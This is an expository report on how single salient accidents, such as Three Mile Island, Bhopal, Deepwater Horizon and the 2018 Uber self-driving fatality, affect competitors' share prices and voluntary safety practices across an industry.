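# How single salient accidents change voluntary safety norms across an industry

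## What makes an accident change an industry's behaviour

A serious accident at one company often changes how its competitors behave, even where no law requires it. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the American utilities that ran reactors set up their own organisation to inspect one another's plants. After most accidents, however, the company repairs the damage, an investigator files a report, and the rest of the industry carries on as before. Political scientists have studied this difference since the 1980s, mainly to explain why governments pass laws after some disasters and not others. Researchers who study organisations have asked the same question about firms, but less often.

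### How an event reaches the agenda

Much of this research goes back to John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which examined why the United States Congress takes up some issues while others wait for years. Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health care and transport policy, and developed the Multiple Streams Framework from those interviews. The framework builds on an older "garbage can" model of decisions in organisations. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises that model as one in which problems and solutions exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon described three streams. The problem stream holds the conditions that people want government to deal with. The policy stream holds proposals, many of them older than the problems they are eventually used to address. The politics stream consists of the party balance,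 the preferences of interest groups and what elected officials take to be the national mood. A "window of opportunity" opens when all three can be joined.

Problems can gain attention through statistics, such as the unemployment rate, or through reports on how existing programmes are doing. Kingdon thought these were often too weak by themselves and that problems "need a little push" from a focusing event. Birkland (2019) points out in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that Kingdon used the term loosely, to cover a crisis or disaster, a symbol that suddenly catches on (the CAT scanner came to stand for rising medical costs), and a policymaker's personal experience. Birkland limits the term to disasters, because only they happen at a definite time and place.

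The narrower definition comes from Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, still call that work the gold standard for research on disaster policy. The definition has five criteria:

- The event is sudden, so that people discover the problem all at once and do not watch it build up in the statistics.
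- It is relatively rare. An ordinary road death, which happens every day, does not qualify.
- It does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, so a near miss can count.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or "community of interest", such as the people who use one product.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time. Officials and companies then have no chance to settle the matter quietly first.

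Scholars disagree about how strictly to apply these tests. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that the COVID-19 pandemic fails them, because experts had expected one and its harm was widespread and prolonged. A 2026 article, *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, treats the pandemic as a prime example of a focusing event. Industrial accidents are usually easier to classify, although more of them than one might expect fail the requirement that everyone learn of the event at the same time.

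Birkland writes of *potential* focusing events because many disasters that meet the definition bring only a burst of bad publicity. School shootings in the United States capture attention but seldom change policy, which DeLeo and colleagues link to rival camps flooding the debate with their own accounts of the problem. By contrast, the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Birkland attributes part of its effect to television pictures of oil on a pristine wilderness. The same spill in an industrial harbour might have looked like one more in a series. In the same paper, Birkland calls his earlier theory incomplete and too mechanical. An event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but it does not create a new policy by itself.

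If an accident is going to change an industry's behaviour, it has to do so fairly quickly. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which the public makes an "alarmed discovery" of a problem, then loses interest as the cost of solving it becomes plain. Birkland explains that people who want change must therefore attach their proposal to the event while the public is still alarmed, and that their opponents need only slow the proceedings until discussion turns to cost. He is less pessimistic than Downs, however, and holds that some events leave lasting institutions behind.

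All of this concerns governments. Firms differ because they can halt an activity the same day without a vote, and they have their own sales and reputation to consider. In *Not All Events Are Attended Equally*, Hoffman and Ocasio (2001) studied the question at the industry level by comparing, in pairs, the press coverage of eight unusual events that affected the environment and the American chemical industry. They assume that an event must become a focus of public attention before it can change an industry, and they ask why some events do. The event need not be an accident. *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book against pesticides, provoked an unprecedented public reaction from chemical companies and their trade associations and cleared the way for tighter government control of pesticides.

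### From accident to shared practice

A *voluntary safety norm* is a safety practice that firms in an industry expect of one another even though no law requires it. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an inspection body founded by the nuclear utilities, worked through such norms. It set standards for running a plant, rated each plant against them and relied on peer pressure among executives (Walker, 2004, *Three Mile Island*), a method one scholar called "management by embarrassment".

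*Retrenchment* is a firm's own decision to stop, slow or restrict an activity after an accident. In March 2018, for example, Toyota paused its tests of self-driving cars on American public roads after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Such a decision does not by itself create a norm, which needs several firms to hold one another to it.

*Defection* means refusing a shared norm, leaving it, or claiming to follow it without doing so. The last is the hardest for outsiders to detect. Both INPO and the government monitored the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom reactor, yet in 1987 it emerged that operators and shift supervisors there routinely slept on duty.

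*Codification* means turning a voluntary practice into a binding rule. American car makers offered seat belts for years before a federal standard made them compulsory in new cars from 1968. A new rule does not prove that anyone learned something, though researchers may be tempted to treat it as proof because it is easy to observe. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) distinguishes new rules from learning, and DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws passed after disasters merely increase funding for existing programmes. The same caution applies when a company announces a new safety policy.

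When an accident changes an industry, the stages tend to follow a recognisable order. The accident becomes public. Customers, investors and neighbours begin to doubt other firms in the same business, which suffer for something they did not do. Some of those firms suspend the activity. If the pressure continues, the firms set up a permanent institution, or a government writes the practice into law. Later some firms defect, and the effort fades as years pass without another accident. The process can stop at any stage, and a law and a private institution can be created at the same time.

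### Near misses and deaths that changed little

Severity helps determine whether an accident changes an industry's behaviour, but accidents with very similar mechanics or death tolls have had very different consequences. DeLeo and colleagues list severity among the conditions that give an event more influence, along with its suddenness, the way people frame it and the institutions already in place.

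On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse nuclear plant near Toledo, Ohio, was running at 9 percent of full power when a disruption in its feed-water system shut the reactor down. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators, facing many alarms and contradictory signs, misread the condition of the core and at one point turned off the emergency cooling pumps. After 22 minutes, one of them recognised that the valve was open and closed a backup valve behind it. The plant suffered no damage and released no radiation.

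According to Walker, the plant's owner, Toledo Edison, investigated the incident but did not change how it prepared operators for such a situation. Safety experts at Babcock and Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, saw the danger and drafted a memorandum to all owners of the company's plants. It cautioned them against shutting off emergency cooling and said that under other conditions the operators' decision to do so would quite possibly have led to a serious loss of coolant. The memorandum made little impression inside the company, which never sent it out. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, studied the incident at length and decided it held no lessons for other plants. One regional inspector, James Creswell, disagreed and took the case to two of the commissioners in early March 1979. One of them, John Ahearne, asked the staff for a report on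 29 March, a day after the accident at Three Mile Island began in another Babcock and Wilcox reactor where a relief valve had also stuck open.

The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 was more severe than the one at Davis-Besse. The reactor was running at 97 percent of full power, and the operators did not find the valve in time to save the core. Yet the presidential commission on the accident, under John Kemeny, judged that the radiation released would have a negligible effect on anyone's physical health. Nobody yet knew that much of the core had melted, so the meltdown cannot explain the reaction of 1979. The public experienced several days of conflicting official statements and an advisory evacuation. Twelve days before the accident, *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a reactor accident, had opened in more than six hundred cinemas, during a bitter national argument over nuclear power.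 In Kingdon's terms, the politics stream was already active. Only specialists knew about Davis-Besse, so it did not meet the condition that the public and policymakers learn of an event together.

Publicity is not enough either. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, checking for air leaks with a lighted candle, set fire to foam sealant. The fire burned for about seven hours, destroyed about two thousand electrical cables, and disabled one reactor's emergency cooling system completely and another's partly. *Newsweek* covered it, and critics cited it as proof that reactors were unsafe. The NRC promptly began work on fire-protection rules. But Walker reports that it concentrated on design, materials and equipment, and did not treat the poor training, failed communications and confused emergency planning as industry-wide problems. Four years later, the investigators of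 Three Mile Island treated those same human failings as central. People had drawn only a narrow lesson from Browns Ferry because they saw it as a cable fire at one plant.

Two deaths involving automated cars show a similar contrast. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S struck a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla's Autopilot was controlling the car's steering and speed. According to Habib, in *Investigation PE 16-007*, the automatic emergency braking gave no warning and did not brake, and the driver took no action. A round of suspensions by other companies followed when the Uber test car killed one person in March 2018, but not after the Tesla crash.

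Each crash killed one person, so the number of deaths doesn't explain the difference. Timing may be part of the explanation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, learned the circumstances of the Tesla crash only when the federal road-safety regulator opened a defect investigation on 28 June 2016, more than seven weeks after the crash. The allocation of blame probably mattered too. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) appeared sixteen months after the crash. The board named the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to yield together with the Tesla driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also faulted Tesla's design, which "permitted the car driver's overreliance on the automation", according to the announcement reproduced in the Center for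 Auto Safety's *Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards* (2017). Still, the probable cause was the conduct of two human drivers, and the man who died was using a product on sale to the public, whereas the pedestrian killed in Arizona had no part in Uber's test. Other developers could much more easily imagine a death like the Uber one in their own road tests than a death like the Tesla one.

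These comparisons show that severity does not fully explain why an accident changes an industry's behaviour. They cannot show which of the other differences mattered most, because several things differed within each pair.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Researchers and journalists mostly write about accidents that changed something, so a collection of such cases will make accidents look influential whether or not they usually are. If researchers call only the influential accidents "focusing events", the claim that focusing events bring change becomes true by definition. Birkland concedes that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody knows how focal an event was until its effects have appeared. His own research allowed two years for this. The remedy is to start from all events of a type and ask which had consequences. Birkland's work on disasters recorded the deaths, the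 property damage and the number of people each event might affect, and compared these with the attention that followed.

Even this misses accidents that left no public trace. Davis-Besse is well known today only because Three Mile Island repeated it, and the NRC spent relatively little in the 1970s on collecting reports from operating reactors, so other similar warnings may have been forgotten. It is also unclear how much of a change in behaviour to attribute to any single accident. DeLeo and colleagues cite research in which one-off events tended not to open windows of opportunity, but experience accumulated over several events did. On that reading, Three Mile Island's effect came partly from being the last in a series of events that included Browns Ferry.

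The other difficulty is that regulators act at the same time as firms. Within two weeks of Three Mile Island, the chief executives of the nuclear utilities had formed a committee, and INPO began work in January 1980. By then the NRC had stopped issuing construction permits and operating licences while it studied the accident, and it was preparing new requirements for training, instruments and emergency planning. Walker quotes the executives as wanting to reduce the "intrusion of government and prescriptive regulation into our management". A practice that firms adopt to forestall a rule is legally voluntary, but it might never have existed without the threat of that rule. It is also hard to divide the credit for results. American reactors had fewer emergency shutdowns and safety system failures after the mid-1980s, but by then INPO's inspections and the NRC's new rules had both been in force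 for years. The NRC shut the Peach Bottom reactor for two years, while INPO pressed the company's board into replacing its chief executive.

Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by studying what firms do in the first days after an accident, before a regulator acts, and by studying practices that no regulator can require. The NTSB's response to the Tesla crash is an example of the second kind. The board issued seven new safety recommendations and repeated two old ones, but it cannot enforce them, so a car maker that followed one did so by choice. That choice was still made under some pressure, because the road-safety regulator that had opened the defect investigation can order a recall.

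## How one company's accident harms its competitors

An accident at one company can cost its competitors money. Customers may avoid their products too, insurers may raise their premiums, and a regulator may impose the same new rules on every firm in the industry. This loss to other firms is called *reputation spillover*, and it gives companies a financial reason to care how carefully their competitors work. Economists have tried to measure it since the early 1980s, mostly from share prices.

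### A reputation held in common

Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett argued in a 2002 book chapter that the firms in an industry share a "reputation commons", similar to a common pasture or fishery, which users can ruin because each keeps the whole gain from taking more and bears only part of the damage. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, a 2008 paper by Barnett and King, restated and tested the theory. It describes a firm's reputation as what observers conclude from the firm's actions over time. Firms share a commons only when observers can't judge each one separately, so that one firm's conduct changes what people think of another. A firm that skimps on safety then keeps the savings while its competitors bear part of the damage from its accidents.

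The argument depends on outsiders knowing little about how safe each firm is. People who live near a chemical plant cannot tell how well it has prepared for a leak, and a safe plant looks much like one that has merely been lucky. Firms in the same industry also tend to use similar processes, so an accident at one is some evidence about the rest, and people who cannot tell which firms are safe will think worse of them all.

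Outsiders may also punish a whole industry for convenience. The American government could not determine which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee to fund the clean-up. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984, insurers became reluctant to cover anything connected with chemicals, including operations that posed no hazard to the public.

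Executives have described their position in similar terms. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, a manager at Amoco, another oil company, complained of having to "live with the sins of our brothers". The founding chairman of INPO, the nuclear utilities' inspection body, said that after Three Mile Island each licensee was "a hostage of each other licensee".

Outsiders learn more from some accidents than from others. Barnett and King cite the psychologists Paul Slovic and Elke Weber, who observed that a train wreck may kill many people yet cause little wider disturbance, because people think they understand trains. A small incident at a nuclear waste store can have far larger social consequences if people take it as a sign of worse to come. Spillover should therefore be greatest where the technology is unfamiliar. A large accident may also change how people interpret smaller ones that follow.

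If the theory is right, a company cannot protect itself just by being careful. It also has to convince outsiders that it differs from its competitors, or get those competitors to be careful too.

### How an event study works

An *event study* compares a company's share price around an event with the price that would be expected from the overall market's movement. It assumes that a share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn. If an accident at one company makes investors expect fewer customers or higher costs at another, the second company's shares should fall as soon as the news arrives.

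The researcher first fixes the day on which investors learned of the accident. Next comes an estimate of how the share normally moves with the market, using perhaps a year of daily prices from before that day. This gives two numbers for each company *i*: a constant *a*, which is the share's usual daily drift, and a slope *b* (its "beta"), which is how far the share tends to move when the market moves by one percent. The abnormal return on day *t* is the actual return minus the return that these numbers predict:

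$$AR_{it} = R_{it} - (a_i + b_i R_{mt})$$

Here $R_{it}$ is the share's return on that day and $R_{mt}$ is the market's. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

Suppose a chemical company has *a* = 0.05 percent and *b* = 0.8, and a competitor's plant explodes just before trading opens on day 1. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Day | Market return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
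|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0% | −0.75% | −2.75% | −2.0% |
| 2 | +0.5% | +0.45% | −0.05% | −0.5% |
| 3 | 0.0% | +0.05% | +0.35% | +0.3% |

The cumulative abnormal return is −2.2 percent. If the company's market value was $5 billion beforehand, the explosion at its competitor cost the company's shareholders about $110 million.

One company's figure is weak evidence, because any share price may move by two percent for unrelated reasons. Researchers therefore average over many companies and test whether chance could have produced the result. This is difficult because share prices in one industry tend to rise and fall together, so a hundred oil shares falling in the same week are not a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

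In *The BP Oil Spill*, Heflin and Wallace studied 162 oil and gas companies after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010. To check whether the period after the explosion stood out, they repeated their calculation for 39 other eight-day periods in which nothing comparable had happened. On 23 April the Coast Guard announced that no oil was leaking from the well, and a day later it announced that oil was leaking. Heflin and Wallace could not decide whether investors had taken the 23rd as good news or bad, so they ran the analysis three ways.

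### Electric utilities after Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 prompted several studies of this kind. The most cited is Bowen, Castanias and Daley's *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1983), which covered 83 electric utilities. Aktar's *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island Nuclear Accidents* (2005) reports its main figures. Five weeks after the accident, the average utility had lost 4 percent, those that drew at least a fifth of their capacity from nuclear power had lost 6.6 percent, and those with Babcock and Wilcox reactors, like the one at Three Mile Island, had lost 6.9 percent.

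The last two figures are close. If investors had been worried only about a faulty design, the owners of Babcock and Wilcox reactors should have done much worse than other nuclear utilities. Investors seem to have marked down nuclear power in general. This fits the theory of a shared reputation, but they would have done the same if they expected new rules for every reactor.

Hill and Schneeweis, also in 1983, compared 34 utilities that had nuclear plants with 30 that had none, and again found the largest losses among the companies most dependent on nuclear power. Aktar cites a 1986 study by Barrett, Heuson and Kolb in which the extra interest that investors demanded on utility bonds rose for all electric companies, including those without reactors, but much more for those with them.

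In *An Event-Time Analysis of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* (1983), Chen, Linke and Zumwalt concluded instead that the accident had a negligible effect on companies other than General Public Utilities, which owned the plant. They followed 17 nuclear and 28 non-nuclear utilities for sixty weeks before and sixty weeks after the accident. When they allowed each share's beta to change after the accident and corrected for the tendency of one week's abnormal return to affect the next, even the owner showed no significant abnormal loss. They repeated the argument in *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident* (1986) and noted that it conflicted with Bowen, Castanias and Daley's result.

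The paper's criticism of the method is fair, since a company's beta can change after a disaster. But its own test was probably too weak to settle the matter. The test detected no loss at General Public Utilities, which cut its dividend and told shareholders in May 1979 that it faced bankruptcy without government help, so it could easily miss a loss of a few percent at other companies. It also averaged returns over more than a year, which would hide a fall that was over in five weeks.

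Another complication is that investors in nuclear utilities already had a reason to worry two weeks before the accident. *Investigation into the risk perceptions of investors* points out that the NRC had ordered five operating plants to shut on 15 March.

Davidson and Thornton (1985), in *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Stock Returns*, found no significant loss among insurers that belonged to the American nuclear insurance pool. American utilities' shares fell after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, even though almost all of their reactors differed in design from the Soviet one. Aktar found larger losses at companies already in trouble with the regulator and at those with reactors near large populations.

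### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value*, Blacconiere and Patten (1994) found that shares in chemical companies other than Union Carbide fell significantly after the leak at Bhopal, the deadliest industrial accident on record. The fall was smaller at firms that had written more about environmental matters in their financial reports before the leak. Blacconiere and Patten inferred that investors saw such reporting as a sign that a company was managing its exposure to future regulation. Heflin and Wallace call the evidence for this smaller fall weak, but they found the same pattern among offshore drillers in 2010.

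If the pattern is real, a company can partly separate itself from its competitors by being open beforehand. But open companies aren't necessarily safer. Heflin and Wallace also cite research finding that firms that released more toxic chemicals published more about the environment, presumably to improve their image.

Competitors' shares also fell only slightly and briefly after Bhopal. *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster* (Kalra, Henderson and Raines, 1995) sorted American chemical companies by whether they used cyanates or isocyanates, the chemical family of the gas that leaked. Union Carbide's shares were down by about 26 percent after twenty trading days. At the worst point, companies that used the related chemicals had lost 2.7 percent and the others 1.7 percent, losses barely distinguishable from chance. Both groups had fully recovered by the twentieth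 day. Kalra and colleagues suggest that the shares fell partly because investors did not know what would follow, and recovered as the uncertainty cleared.

The more lasting effect was on how investors treated later accidents. Barnett and King studied 92 accidents that injured or killed someone at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000. They measured the five-day abnormal returns of other companies with chemical operations after each accident, and left out Bhopal as too extreme. Their sample contained 735 companies.

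Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their share value. Between Bhopal and the end of 1989, it cost them about 1.1 percent. The companies that had the accidents lost an average of about 1 percent per accident over the whole twenty years, so in the late 1980s a competitor's accident could cost a chemical company roughly as much as one of its own. An environmental spokesman at Monsanto said at the time that "every chemical incident becomes a national story now".

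After 1989 the spillover became negligible. The industry's trade association had just introduced Responsible Care, a code of conduct that required members, among other things, to inform neighbours about risks. According to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004), the companies hoped the code would improve the industry's reputation.

Many other things changed around 1990, so the timing alone proves little. Barnett and King tested whether concern had simply faded with the years since Bhopal and found no sign that it had. They also found that, before the code, an accident at a member of the association did about 0.8 of a percentage point more harm to other companies than an accident at a non-member. Under the code, that difference disappeared. However, members' own shares were no better protected than non-members' when another company had an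 accident. The code seems to have reduced the harm that a member's accident did to other companies, which helps the industry but gives individual companies little reason to join.

These estimates are less reliable than the number of observations suggests. Barnett and King's more than 30,000 pairings of a company with an accident came from only 92 accidents, and about 4 percent of them date from before Bhopal, so the figure of 0.3 percent is based on only a few accidents. The fall in spillover also does not show that the plants had become safer. Barnett and King suspect that the companies had become better at explaining themselves, but they did not measure how much members told their neighbours.

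### When a competitor gains

An accident can also send customers to a competitor. In 1982 somebody put poison in capsules of Tylenol, then the best-selling pain reliever in the United States. After a short truce, the makers of two similar brands, Anacin-3 and Datril, began running ads about safety. Both reported gaining some ground on Tylenol, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product*.

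Investors nevertheless concluded that the poisonings were bad for the whole industry. Mitchell (1989), in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, found that Johnson & Johnson, which made Tylenol, lost far more in share value than the poisonings directly cost it, and that other producers of pain relievers also lost value. Barnett and King cite Mitchell's estimate of $4.06 billion for the whole over-the-counter drug industry. Heflin and Wallace list a 1992 study of the case by Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain among studies that mostly found losses at other companies in the industry. Of the later poisonings that Mitchell examined, only a second Tylenol case in 1986 brought significant losses. The other brands involved were much less prominent.

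After a competitor's accident, a company can gain customers and still lose value, because people trust the whole industry less or because new safety measures will raise its costs. Its share price reflects only the net effect of these gains and losses.

Competitors usually lost overall, even where customers could switch easily. Jarrell and Peltzman found in 1985 that when one drug company recalled a product, a portfolio of fifty competitors' shares fell by about 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. A buyer put off by a Ford recall could have bought a Chevrolet, so investors must have expected some cost to General Motors that outweighed the extra sales.

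The main exception is the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Patten and Nance (1998) found that other oil companies' shares rose after it, despite Amoco's complaint about being blamed for other companies' mistakes. An accident that interrupts supply can raise competitors' prices, and in a commodity business the extra revenue may outweigh the damage to the industry's reputation.

Deepwater Horizon had little effect on the oil supply. The BP well would have produced about 40,000 barrels a day, while the United States used nearly 19 million. Some drivers avoided BP petrol stations, but BP owned few of them, and the petrol sold at any station often came from several producers. Heflin and Wallace found no reliable change in the value of the industry as a whole, but shares in the 29 companies that drilled offshore in American waters fell more than in any of the ordinary periods used for comparison.

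Competitors are most likely to gain when the cause of an accident seems specific to one company and buyers need the product anyway, or when the accident makes the product scarce. They are more likely to lose when they use the same process as that company or work in the same place, and when a regulator is likely to treat them all alike. The evidence comes from a few well-known cases, and nobody has tested these conditions against one another.

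### What share prices cannot show

Heflin and Wallace separate four reasons why one company's disaster might change another's value. Investors may expect stricter rules, similar disasters at other companies, a change in supply and demand, or tax breaks and other government favours that make up for the cost of new rules. An event study measures the combined effect of these expectations, because a share price reflects all of them.

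A fall in competitors' shares doesn't by itself show that companies share a reputation, because shares could fall in the same way if investors expected expensive regulation. After Three Mile Island, expected regulation is at least as plausible an explanation as lost public trust. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as a sudden and permanent increase in safety regulation, after which state commissions also became less willing to let utilities recover their operating costs. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, the US government stopped issuing permits for new deepwater wells for six months and suspended work on 33 others in the Gulf of Mexico. These restrictions alone might explain why only the offshore drillers lost value.

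Expected regulation and lost public trust are hard to separate as causes of this harm, since politicians often regulate an industry because the public has stopped trusting it. The difference still matters to a company's managers. They may lobby against a rule or adopt a milder practice to forestall it, but defeating the rule will not restore the public's trust.

When competitors' share prices don't fall after an accident, the reason is also unclear. Bowen, Castanias and Daley pointed out that utilities' shares would not have moved if investors had trusted regulators to compensate the companies in full.

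Share prices also don't show why managers act. In the year after Deepwater Horizon, oil companies wrote more in their annual reports about their plans for handling a disaster, even if they had no offshore operations in American waters. They did this although the industry as a whole had suffered no detectable loss. Barnett and King take no position on whether losses as small as those they measured led chemical companies to create Responsible Care. They believe that fear of another large accident was part of the reason, but they could not measure that fear by studying 92 smaller ones.

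## The first response: which companies suspend work, and for how long

After a competitor's accident, a company first has to decide whether to keep working. Within days of the fatal Uber self-driving car crash in March 2018, several other developers announced whether they would continue their own road tests.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's self-driving division had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own experimental driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

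The NTSB found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to make an emergency stop only if braking could prevent a crash altogether, and otherwise to rely on the operator. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had been looking down for about five seconds. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car struck Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

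Uber had removed two safeguards that might have helped. It had switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking because their radar might interfere with Uber's. Volvo's simulations suggested that these systems could have prevented the crash or made it less severe. In September and October 2017, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Previously, one person watched the road and the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber installed a tablet that made the recording simpler, then gave both jobs to one operator, which let it run more test cars. Fortune (2018) reported that some employees had objected on safety grounds. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and took away a colleague who could have spotted a hazard or reminded the operator to watch the road.

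Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings, even though they had caught 18 people breaking the ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. The division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes in the previous 18 months, according to a Reuters item in NDTV's *Uber Accident*.

The board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and attributed several contributing factors to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing and noted that Herzberg, whose blood contained methamphetamine, had crossed where she should not have. The probable cause was human inattention in the Tesla crash of 2016 too, so the board's findings cannot explain why competitors reacted to one death and not the other. The NTSB also published its Tempe findings twenty months after the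 crash, when the other developers had made their decisions within about ten days of it.

### Who stopped and who kept driving

Uber stopped all its road tests the next day, in Tempe, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto (Korosec, 2018, *Uber Halts All Self-Driving Car Testing After Fatal Accident*). Four other developers also stopped testing: Toyota, the chipmaker Nvidia, and two companies that tested in Boston, nuTonomy and Optimus Ride.

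| Company | Stopped | Reason given | Voluntary? | Resumed on public roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 19 March 2018 | Precaution while it reviewed its testing and safety culture | Yes, though Arizona's order followed on 26 March | 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh |
| nuTonomy and Optimus Ride | About 20 March | Boston's request | No | Cleared by the city about a week later |
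| Nvidia | A day or two after the news; reported on 27 March | To learn from the crash | Yes | No date given |
| Toyota | By 22 March | To let its test drivers "emotionally process" the death | Yes | Still paused in May 2018; testing again by 2019 |

Toyota said it could not speculate on the cause of the crash and wanted to give its drivers time "to settle their feelings", according to AFP's *Toyota suspends self-driving car tests after Uber death* (2018). The company's explanation did not mention any doubt about its technology. An Nvidia spokesperson, by contrast, called the crash a reminder of how difficult the technology was, as Edelstein (2018) reported in *Nvidia Suspends Self-Driving Car Tests in Response to Uber Crash*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "There's no question that everyone in the industry should pause", according to an unofficial copy of a Verge report.

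Most of the industry did not suspend testing after the Uber crash. Automotive Fleet's *Arizona Halts Uber's Autonomous Testing* (2018) listed Ford, Nissan, General Motors and Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, as still testing. Ford said it would wait for more facts before deciding whether to change anything. General Motors, whose subsidiary Cruise tested around Phoenix, gave no reason in that article. BMW told AFP that the crash would not affect its project, and a Hyundai executive said only that the company would move more cautiously.

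Waymo's chief executive said its technology would have avoided the crash. The same week, the company announced that it would buy up to 20,000 Jaguar cars and launch a commercial ride service in Phoenix before the end of the year.

Only two competitors are on record as stopping by choice, out of the several dozen developers the NTSB counted. There may have been others, since a small developer could have kept its cars off the road for two weeks without anyone writing about it. Nvidia had stopped for about a week before reporters found out, and on 27 March Automotive Fleet was still reporting that Toyota was the only company besides Uber to have cut back.

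The pauses were also partial. Toyota kept testing on closed circuits. Nvidia, which had only five self-driving test cars, continued testing on private tracks and in simulation, and its staff still drove cars manually on public roads to collect data, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Pauses Self-Driving Vehicle Testing*.

### Orders and requests from governments

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had courted self-driving companies with light regulation. On 26 March he suspended Uber's right to test in the state. In a letter to Uber's chief executive, quoted in *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor* (Korosec, 2018), he called the crash "an unquestionable failure". Uber's cars had already been off the road for a week, so the order affected when they could return. Uber had about half of its 200 self-driving cars in Arizona. It also told California that it would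 not renew its testing permit, which ran out on 31 March, and in May it permanently closed the Arizona operation.

The order applied only to Uber. Arizona set no new conditions for other developers, and the NTSB pointed out in November 2019 that they could still test there exactly as Uber had before the crash.

Boston, by contrast, asked two companies that had done nothing wrong to stop testing. Its mayor spoke of putting the programme on hold "for a couple of days" (WBUR, *Boston's Walsh Puts Self-Driving Vehicle Tests On Hold After Arizona Fatality*, 2018). NuTonomy said in a statement that it had "complied with the City of Boston's request" (Insurance Journal, *NuTonomy Temporarily Halts Self-Driving Tests After Boston Asks*, 2018). The city reviewed both companies' safety procedures and let them restart on conditions that included emergency braking on every vehicle (CBS News, *Self-Driving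 Vehicle Testing Will Resume In Boston*).

NuTonomy probably would not have stopped testing if the city had not asked. A year earlier, another driver had hit an Uber test car in Tempe and flipped it onto its side. Uber suspended its programme and resumed two days later, while nuTonomy's chief executive said that his company would keep testing, as Government Technology reported in *NuTonomy Continues Self-Driving Testing After Driverless Uber Crash*. That crash killed nobody, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the city's request mattered more than the company's own concern.

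### How long the pauses lasted

NuTonomy paused for about a week and Uber for nine months. Toyota's pause, which began out of concern for its drivers, lasted at least until May. By then, according to another copied Verge report, a spokesperson was saying that the break had allowed Toyota to upgrade its test cars and that road tests would resume "in a few weeks". Because Toyota had also come to use the pause for engineering work, its length is a poor measure of how cautious the crash had made the company.

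Uber had less freedom to choose its restart date. It hoped to be back in Pittsburgh by the summer of 2018, but the mayor, William Peduto, learned of this from social media and objected. Bloomberg's *Uber Plans to Resume Testing Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh After Deadly Crash* (2018) reports that his terms were for Uber to wait until the federal investigation had finished and to keep its self-driving cars to 25 mph. Uber accepted the speed limit but restarted eleven months before the NTSB adopted its investigation report.

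Uber also resumed testing on a much smaller scale. Before the crash, it had tested at up to 45 mph, after dark and among crowds of pedestrians. It restarted with "a handful" of cars driving between two company offices, according to Insurance Journal (2018). Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on, and the software no longer suppressed braking when a crash was unavoidable. In November 2019, twenty months after Herzberg's death, Uber was still testing only on that route, a one-mile loop.

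### What remained afterwards

When Uber restarted, it put two people in each car again. It also installed a camera that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away from the road for several seconds.

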